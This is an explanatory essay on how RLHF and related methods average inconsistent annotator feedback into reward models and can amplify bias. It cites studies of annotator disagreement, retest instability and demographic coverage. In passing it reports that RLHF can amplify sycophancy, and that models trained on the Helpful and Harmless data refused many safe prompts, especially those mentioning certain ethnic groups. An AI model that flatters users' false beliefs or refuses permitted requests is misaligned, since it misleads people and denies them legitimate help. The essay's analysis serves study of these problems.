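# How preference-based fine-tuning can amplify bias by averaging inconsistent human feedback

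## How are language models trained on human preferences, and where is feedback averaged?

In preference-based fine-tuning, people compare a language model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers people preferred. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, while preference training gets it to answer the question, follow the instruction and keep to a certain tone. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its roots to revealed preference theory in economics, the idea that an observer can infer what people want from what they choose. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano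 and colleagues with popularising the method as developers now use it.

Annotators, who compare the model's answers, disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier choices. The standard methods still give each answer a single score and train the model to produce answers that score highly. The scores can reflect a prejudice that most annotators share, even one that none of them would state aloud, and can leave out the preferences of a minority. Training can then turn a small bias in the scores into a large one in the model's behaviour.

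### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a short story. Response A praises the story and suggests one change, while response B lists its faults. An annotator reads the prompt and both responses and picks the one they prefer. This choice is called a comparison. The simplest record of it contains only the prompt, the winner and the loser, without the annotator's reasons or how much better the winner was.

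OpenAI has retired InstructGPT, its 2022 model, but documented each step of its training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was the base policy, meaning the probability distribution over responses before preference training. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, but all comparisons from one ranking reflect the same person's taste. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore follows the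 researchers' preferences too.

Annotators cannot judge every response that a model will ever produce. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

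P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, A is predicted to win about 73% of choices, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Developers fit the network by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Only differences between scores matter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the model that training produces.

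Now let 100 annotators judge the two comments on the short story, and let 60 choose A. Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The average log-likelihood is 0.6 × ln σ(d) + 0.4 × ln(1 − σ(d)), and its slope with respect to d is 0.6 − σ(d). The slope reaches zero when σ(d) = 0.6, that is, when

d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

The fitted gap is the log of the odds in the vote, so it depends only on praise winning by 60 to 40. It would be the same even if the 60 cared a little and the 40 cared a great deal.

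### From a score to a trained model

The last step of RLHF changes the language model so that it produces responses with higher scores, while a penalty holds it near the base policy. Training seeks the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained policy ‖ base policy).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each response the trained model produces, the calculation divides the response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the base policy and takes the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over all the responses the trained model produces. It is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the trained model often gives answers that the base policy would almost never give. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is used because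 the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without a restraint the trained model can lose its variety and settle on a single high-scoring answer.

β is the optimisation strength. A larger β weakens the penalty on drift, so training can change the model more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β this way, but Rafailov and colleagues, like many others, use it for the multiplier on the penalty, so in their notation a larger β strengthens the penalty.

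If training could choose any distribution it liked, the best one would have a simple form:

trained probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here y is a response and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of this distribution, π*, the objective is (ln Z)/β − (1/β) × KL(trained policy ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the trained policy, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when the trained policy equals π*, so the objective is highest there. The optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. For the short story, the odds of A against B are multiplied by exp(0.405 × β), or 1.5 to the power β.

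Real training only approximates this formula. Developers commonly use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the network in small steps. Shapira and colleagues treat the formula as the limit that PPO approaches when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible network. Most of the theory about bias in RLHF concerns that limit.

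Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the closed form to express the reward in terms of the trained policy: (1/β) × ln(trained probability / base probability), plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the Bradley–Terry likelihood can use the policy's own probabilities in place of scores. Training then resembles ordinary classification on a fixed set of comparisons. Each update makes the winner more probable and the loser less so, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO simplifies the engineering but pools annotators in the same way. On the 60/40 vote, its ideal solution still multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power β.

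Best-of-N draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through the simplest case, in which the model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher. The procedure returns the lower-scoring output only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1/2 to the power N, or about 6% with four draws. Because the procedure uses only the order of the scores, praise that leads by 0.405 is chosen just as often as praise that leads by 4. N, like β, controls how far the output distribution moves from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. Best-of-N can also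 be used in training, and Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 model on the highest-scoring responses.

### Where the annotators become one

A developer can combine people's judgments before any fitting starts, by collecting several on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. This cleans the data if the minority votes are mistakes, but exaggerates the split if they are real preferences. For example, if 60% of a population prefers A and 40% prefers B, the majority of a random panel of five will choose A about 68% of the time. A reward model trained on those majority labels would fit a gap of about 0.77 instead of 0.405. If the whole population voted on each pair, the label would be A every time, and no finite gap would fit best because a larger one would always make the data more probable. InstructGPT mostly avoided this step because most comparisons had only one annotator, as more would have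 cost too much.

When each comparison is judged by one annotator, the feedback is averaged as the reward model is fitted. The model takes only the prompt and the response as input, so the annotator's identity is hidden context, meaning something that affects a choice but isn't given to the model. The fit therefore returns the same reward difference, 0.405, whether 60 people always want praise and 40 always want criticism, or all 100 waver and pick praise six times in ten. Casper and colleagues note that the usual formal account of RLHF assumes a single human with a single reward function, and they list several ways it departs from reality. Over many responses, fitting one reward model to a divided group's pooled judgments approximates a voting rule called the Borda count. Annotators' influence is also uneven. InstructGPT's loss counted each prompt once, however many responses it came with,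 so annotators who ranked more prompts had more influence.

A reward model trained on pooled feedback can still predict people's choices fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted 69.6% of that group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. The small drop is evidence against the worry that a reward model merely memorises its own annotators' preferences. But all five groups had come through the same hiring process, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of people that process would not have reached.

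Preferences are merged one last time at release, because a developer usually serves one model to everybody. A member of the 40 who asks about a short story gets responses from the same distribution as a member of the 60. Better labels or a reward model that kept every annotator's taste separate would not change this, as long as one policy has to serve everyone. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no training process can match everyone's preferences at once. They doubted that the average annotator was always the right target, and suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of annotators from that group might deserve extra weight.

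### Amplified compared with what?

Bias amplification means that a trait becomes more frequent in the trained model than in a baseline, and researchers use two baselines. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's false belief, and count any rise above the base policy's rate as amplification. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) instead uses the split in annotators' preferences as the baseline. It calls reproducing that split "preference matching" and the extreme failure to do so "preference collapse".

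A model can amplify a preference relative to its base policy without amplifying it relative to the annotators. Suppose the base policy writes praise (A) half the time and criticism (B) half the time, and is trained on the 60/40 vote. At β = 1, the trained model praises in 60% of its answers, which is more than the base policy but exactly matches the annotators. At β = 2, it praises in 69%, more than either. If the base policy instead praises only 20% of the time, training at β = 1 raises that to 27%, which is still less than half the annotators' 60%. The match in the first example came from the even starting point, and the KL penalty does not produce it in general.

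Neither the base policy nor the annotators' split is a moral standard. The base policy reflects whatever it learned in pretraining, so returning to it may be no improvement. Reproducing the annotators' split can also be a problem. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, if half of all people believe a common misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it in half of its answers. A 60/40 mixture may be a fair outcome for the tone of a comment on a story, but it would be a poor one for a question of fact.

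### Human ratings in late 2026

Developers have found other sources of feedback since InstructGPT used 40 contractors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and programming where correctness matters. It also notes that synthetic data is making post-training less dependent on human labour. However, it calls RLHF the "principal paradigm" for fine-tuning and classes post-training as highly labour-intensive.

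Press reports from September 2026 indicate that this is true of OpenAI. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that the company employs hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of candidate replies. In one of the instruction guides, the required style is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves contractors to rely heavily on their own sense of warmth. Cox also saw documents in which contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. OpenAI is therefore using human ratings in part to reduce sycophancy, which human ratings can also strengthen, according to the analysis by Shapira and colleagues.

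Other developers have confirmed less. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", a phrase that would cover both human and model preferences. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much weight human ratings carry relative to automatic checks and synthetic data, and Bengio and colleagues describe public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed as limited. Human ratings probably matter most where no automatic check exists, such as for tone, personal advice and contested opinion, where annotators also have reason to disagree.

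## How inconsistent is human feedback, and how much of the inconsistency is noise?

Annotators can disagree because their preferences consistently differ or because each person's judgments vary from one occasion to the next. A reward model fits the same scores in either case. Averaging hides real, consistent differences between people. Variation within one person is closer to measurement error, which averaging reduces if it is random but not if it is biased in one direction. To separate the two, a researcher needs several people's judgments of the same pair of responses and one person's judgments of it on two occasions, but preference datasets rarely include repeat judgments.

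### Disagreement between annotators

Many public datasets don't show even the disagreement between people, because their creators collected only one judgment per pair of responses or published only a combined judgment. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two of these datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. They picked a response or called a tie, and marked their favourite as significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers took the difference between the two scores as the preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs that annotators disagreed about most.

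Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Experts agree only somewhat more. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts.

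Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why people disagreed, and identified ten causes. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
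| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Holding back because a request seems unsafe | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
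| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or forgave | 14% | 24% |

Errors played a part in only 14% of the diverging pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, contrary to the usual practice of treating dissent as noise. Their coding partly supports this conclusion, since it shows that the two responses usually differed in some way that people could reasonably weigh differently. But the researchers assigned the causes themselves, and when three of them coded the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The coding also does not show that an annotator who chose the shorter answer would choose it again.

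Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on these judgments and, on held-out pairs, measured the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, where 0.5 means no preference. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority preferences averaged 0.786 on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice and 0.798 on diverging pairs. The corresponding HelpSteer2 averages were 0.751 and 0.722. Training on every annotator's judgment separately lowered these probabilities overall but barely helped the models distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones. The two averages on MultiPref were 0.663 and 0.669.

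A reward model that fit the judgments perfectly would give contested pairs smaller score gaps than agreed ones, but a real one is trained on only a few judgments of any one pair and has to generalise from others. If longer answers usually win, it may score the longer answer much higher even where people disagree about length. Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they did check whether a small score gap signals disagreement. On their measure, guessing would score 0.5, and every reward model that gives a single score got between 0.400 and 0.494. Models that predict a range of scores did better.

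Replacing people with an AI judge would not reliably reveal where people disagree. On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner a little less often when annotators disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

### One annotator on two occasions

The most direct recent evidence on how consistently people judge chatbot responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Annotators compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Ten annotators returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they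 had first called a response much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

The sample is too small to establish the difference between strong and slight preferences, and the overall rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%. A move to "about the same" also counts as a change, so not every change was a reversal. But the researchers had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, so near-identical answers are unlikely to explain the instability.

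Suppose an annotator prefers one response in each pair but picks it only with probability p each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is then p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. So an annotator who contradicts themselves on about a third of repeated comparisons may still have a clear preference and choose the response they prefer 80% of the time.

If four such annotators with identical tastes judged the same pair, they would be unanimous with probability 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴, or about 41%, and would split the other 59% of the time. MultiPref's panels of four diverged on only 39% of pairs, although that count leaves out splits in which nobody felt strongly. In principle, then, wavering alone could produce as much disagreement as Zhang and colleagues found. The calculation uses a rate from ten people doing a different task, so it doesn't estimate how much disagreement is noise,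 but it does show that a disagreement rate alone can't tell us.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger retest using moral choices instead of chatbot responses. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time. The 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions departed from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. By the formula above, someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time would give matching answers on about 68% of pairs of occasions, so the least stable kidney choices were about as unstable as the chatbot comparisons.

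The changes were partly systematic. People changed their answers more when a choice involved many trade-offs and when they considered more of the patients' features. Some relied increasingly on a single feature over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or working out what they thought. Their early answers are the better guide if they were tired, but the later ones are better if they were still working out their views. The choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and averaging all the sessions would mix more reliable answers with less reliable ones either way.

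Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were steady in both. The study may have underestimated the rate of instability, because the 404 of 1,410 participants who came back and passed every attention check were probably among the more careful.

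### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey researchers knew of this problem long before language models existed, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this earlier work to RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. That is why people can make different choices about a treatment depending on whether a doctor describes it as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

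Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about the annotator's values. A constructed preference carries some, but also depends on the circumstances in which the question is asked. A measurement artefact arises when the task goes wrong, for instance because the annotator misread the response. A genuine preference stays the same over time and across different wordings, though it may not yet be fully formed.

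These types matter for training because only some of them fit the usual statistical reading of inconsistency. On that reading, an annotator who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can reasonably learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. They reject it for non-attitudes, where the percentages don't reflect a preference, and for choices that depend on features such as wording or presentation order, which the model should not learn. They also point out that repeating a question cannot catch every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own meaning consistently.

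Their first test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries talked with chatbots and scored the responses. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). One participant said "Hello", received an ordinary offer of help, and gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 and then 15. Not seeing the number can explain differences of a few points, but it can hardly explain differences of 74 or 90.

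Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The constructed preferences included a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored both 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration came to mind first.

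The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so 57% is the share of non-attitudes among contradictions. They acknowledge that they cannot use it to estimate how often annotators lack opinions in general. They also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is no surprise that they classified every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude.

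The paper's broader count for PRISM is even less certain. Of 683 pairs with near-identical prompts, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of those 136 involved identical responses. In the rest, the annotator may have liked one response better than the other. The rate rises to 54.9% in a robustness check with a much wider pool of pairs, so it depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

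The timing of the repeated scores is also unclear. *PRISM-X* (2026) says that participants in PRISM conversations scored two new responses from the same model at every turn after the first. If the two responses were identical, a participant could have scored the same text twice on one screen. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the repeated scores as coming from separate occasions, but some of the inconsistencies may have occurred within a single sitting.

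### Inconsistency that leans towards leniency

Evenly scattered non-attitudes would do little lasting damage, because high and low scores would cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues' most important claim is that they found directional inconsistency, meaning unstable or mistaken judgments that lean one way. They looked for it in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

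PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. In one pair, the request is for how to manipulate boron levels in a nuclear reactor while defeating its safety systems. One annotator scored the first wording 100 and the second 0.

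Such swings cancel in the average when annotators move in opposite directions by similar amounts. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of annotators moved by more than 30 points between wordings, but they moved in both directions and the average only went from 48.2 to 49.3. In the reactor pair, 24.2% moved that far, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. More annotators would only have made the estimate of that gap more precise. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the first reactor prompt may really sound worse because it mentions ignoring alarms.

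For their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. They sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, measured how much an annotator's scores varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation expected in a random selection of the same annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores varied as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Annotators with higher ratios tended to give lower harm scores (correlation −0.65). The more consistent half of annotators scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

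If the less consistent annotators are making mistakes, their errors pull the average towards leniency, and hiring more people like them would not correct it. A developer who used that average to decide which requests a model should refuse would end up with a model that refuses too few. Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful.

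However, the ratio measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether they contradict themselves, and some of those prompts are worse than others. An annotator who scores graphic animal cruelty above mild cruelty gets a higher ratio than one who gives every animal-cruelty prompt 100. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Ghafouri and colleagues count it as correct to score a graphic prompt above a mild one. Some of the annotators labelled "inconsistent" may just be distinguishing more finely between prompts.

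The scale's upper limit could also produce part of the correlation. For example, a lenient annotator might score five mild prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five serious ones 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter annotator ranks all ten the same way but adds 30 points to each, stopping at 100. Three of the serious prompts then share the top score, so the strict annotator's scores vary less within that group. If the mild and serious prompts are the two themes, the average ratio is 0.27 for the lenient annotator and 0.24 for the strict one, so the strict one looks more consistent even though they differ only in strictness. Dividing by each person's overall variation only partly removes this effect. The effect is small in this example, and its size in PluriHarms would depend on how many scores are near 100. Repeating the analysis without those scores would show how much of the correlation remains.

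The consequences may be smaller than they first appear. The 13.2-point gap is between the two halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. In their appendix, they report that 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, but they do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Verdicts on borderline prompts can change whenever the panel changes, so a fair test would also remove annotators at random and count how many verdicts change as a result.

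The result also does not directly apply to RLHF, where annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. An annotator who tends to give low harm scores would give them to both responses, so the tendency would cancel out in the comparison. It would affect the reward model only if lenient annotators also chose differently, for instance by preferring an answer where stricter ones preferred a refusal. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

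Ghafouri and colleagues address the objection that noise averages out over many judgments. They reply that some inconsistency depends on wording and leans one way, so averaging may not remove it. A more sophisticated version of the objection is that statistical models can give each annotator their own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that one noise model cannot distinguish an uninformative response from one that is informative only under a particular wording. Their first reply depends on evidence that the inconsistency leans one way, and the reactor pair supports this better than the inconsistency ratio does.

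Averages of human feedback can be stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not, which is good evidence that random error had largely cancelled. The comparison cannot detect a bias that raters share, because that bias would appear in both halves.

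Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they remain among people who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently, and because they vary with the wording and type of content. They also found that annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so a developer could not use those characteristics to screen out inconsistent annotators. Still, passing an attention check does not prove that someone read every response. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 47 and then 1 to a chatbot that had only repeated the question back, and the researchers attributed the 47 to careless reading.

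A developer could measure inconsistency much more directly by having annotators judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, until each annotator has judged 15 to 20 items twice. They estimate that this adds 5–10% to the work.

### Strain and fatigue

Working conditions might lead many annotators to err in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis, but no data from people who compare chatbot responses.

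If a fifth of comparisons came from annotators under strain, and strain raised the chance of choosing the more validating response from 50% to 65%, the pooled share would be 53%. A Bradley–Terry model would then fit a score gap of 0.12 where there should be none, and a larger workforce would not shrink that gap. If annotators worked in groups of 200 under shared conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 of them would provide only as much information as about 48 independent people. This correlation would make the pooled share less precise but would not itself push it in either direction. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

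Evidence that annotators work under strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reporters and researchers have documented repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little psychological support. Some of the same contractors may also compare chatbot responses, but public records rarely show who does which task. There is even less evidence about ordinary tiredness. Keswani and colleagues suggest mental fatigue as one possible reason people simplified their kidney choices, but they did not test this.

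Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five predictions and a pilot study. The pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, to check whether software can reliably detect the style of emotional support they describe. It could not show that strained annotators caused that style, and GPT-4o, not people, rated the new preference comparisons used to train Tulu 3. The prediction closest to their hypothesis is that annotators favor unconditional validation more as they are exposed to more distressing material. Testing it would require records of individual annotators' work, which outsiders do not have.

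## Does the feedback cover the people and the behaviour that matter?

Even consistent annotators could mislead a developer, because they can only judge what they see. Coverage is how far the feedback includes the people, prompts and responses that matter for the behaviour the developer wants. A dataset may leave out people who would notice a problem, prompts that would reveal it, or a response the annotator would have preferred to the two on offer. Comparisons also limit what annotators can express, since choosing A over B doesn't show whether A was good. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't fill these gaps.

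### Who gives the feedback

Suppose 5% of potential annotators would notice that a response contains an insult, while the other 95% prefer that response because it reads better. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The inoffensive response wins the vote only if at least two notice, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice discards nearly every judgment from annotators who noticed the insult. Keeping every judgment preserves the 5%, but the insulting response still wins easily. A Bradley–Terry model would score it 2.9 higher than the inoffensive one, compared with 4.9 higher on the majority labels.

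When the workforce is small, luck also affects whether anyone notices the insult. A random group of 40 people, about the number who worked on InstructGPT, has a 13% chance of including nobody who would notice it. Companies do not hire at random, and outsiders know little about whom they hire. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and lists who these people are among the field's open questions.

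PRISM, the source of some of the contradictory scores discussed above, tried to collect feedback from a wider range of people. It recruited English speakers through the crowdwork platform Prolific, including groups that roughly matched the British and US censuses, and linked every score to a profile of the person who gave it. The sample still leans white, Western and educated.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* uses these scores to simulate choosing one chatbot for everybody. The researchers repeatedly drew a panel from the US sample, found which of 21 existing models the panel rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model would have suited different groups. Panels of 10 picked a poor model more often than panels of 100. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited other participants less well. A developer who looked only at the average across the whole population would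 have preferred panels of 100 white participants to representative panels, even though the all-white panels' choices left non-white participants worse off.

No panel could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model was the top choice of only 45% of the US participants who saw it alongside other models. It was still a clear favourite, since choosing at random among four models would give 25%.

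Rankings also varied by region. One Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Random groups of 100 people also disagreed about the top ten, so some of this variation may be due to chance. PRISM compared finished models and didn't train any, so its results show how the choice of annotators changes the rankings, but not how much it would change a model trained on their feedback.

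### Which prompts they see

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset also shows that different people raise different subjects to some extent. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants outside the US asked about abortion less often than those in the US. About 11% of the links that the researchers tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 1%. But 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random draws would be, so people of different backgrounds mostly wrote about the same subjects. The instructions also had a strong effect on topics. People asked to discuss something controversial raised subjects such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, while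 conversations without that instruction leaned towards recipes, travel and popular culture.

A dataset can also mention a group many times and still cover it badly if the group appears in only one kind of conversation. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, published in 2022, has two parts. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke it into harmful replies and were given no definition of harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the data and found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part. A model could learn from this to associate certain groups with harmful conversations.

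The auditors tested that possibility by training three older models with DPO. They chose models that had not already had extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from this dataset. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of the dataset, another on the full dataset, and a third on a filtered dataset that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms.

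| Base model | Safe prompts refused: helpful part only | Safe prompts refused: full data | Safe prompts refused: filtered data | Unsafe prompts refused: full data | Unsafe prompts refused: filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Refusal rates differed widely between groups. After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older".

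This is direct evidence that the contents of a preference dataset changed trained models, but weaker evidence that the identity terms caused the change. Filtering them out reduced refusals of safe prompts in two models but not in Pythia. It also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so part of the improvement may come from a general drop in refusals. In addition, the auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would wrongly count an apology for not understanding the question as a refusal.

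### Which responses they can choose between

Return to the short story, where response A praises it and B lists its faults. Add C, which rewrites the opening, and D, which asks what the writer was aiming for. Suppose annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, and that A and C each win by 60 to 40. The data then fix two gaps, r(A) − r(B) and r(C) − r(D), at 0.405 each, but leave B against C undetermined. Adding 3 to the scores of both A and B changes neither gap, so these two sets of scores fit the data equally well:

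| | A (praise) | B (faults) | C (rewrite) | D (question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Another solution | 3.405 | 3 | 0.405 | 0 |

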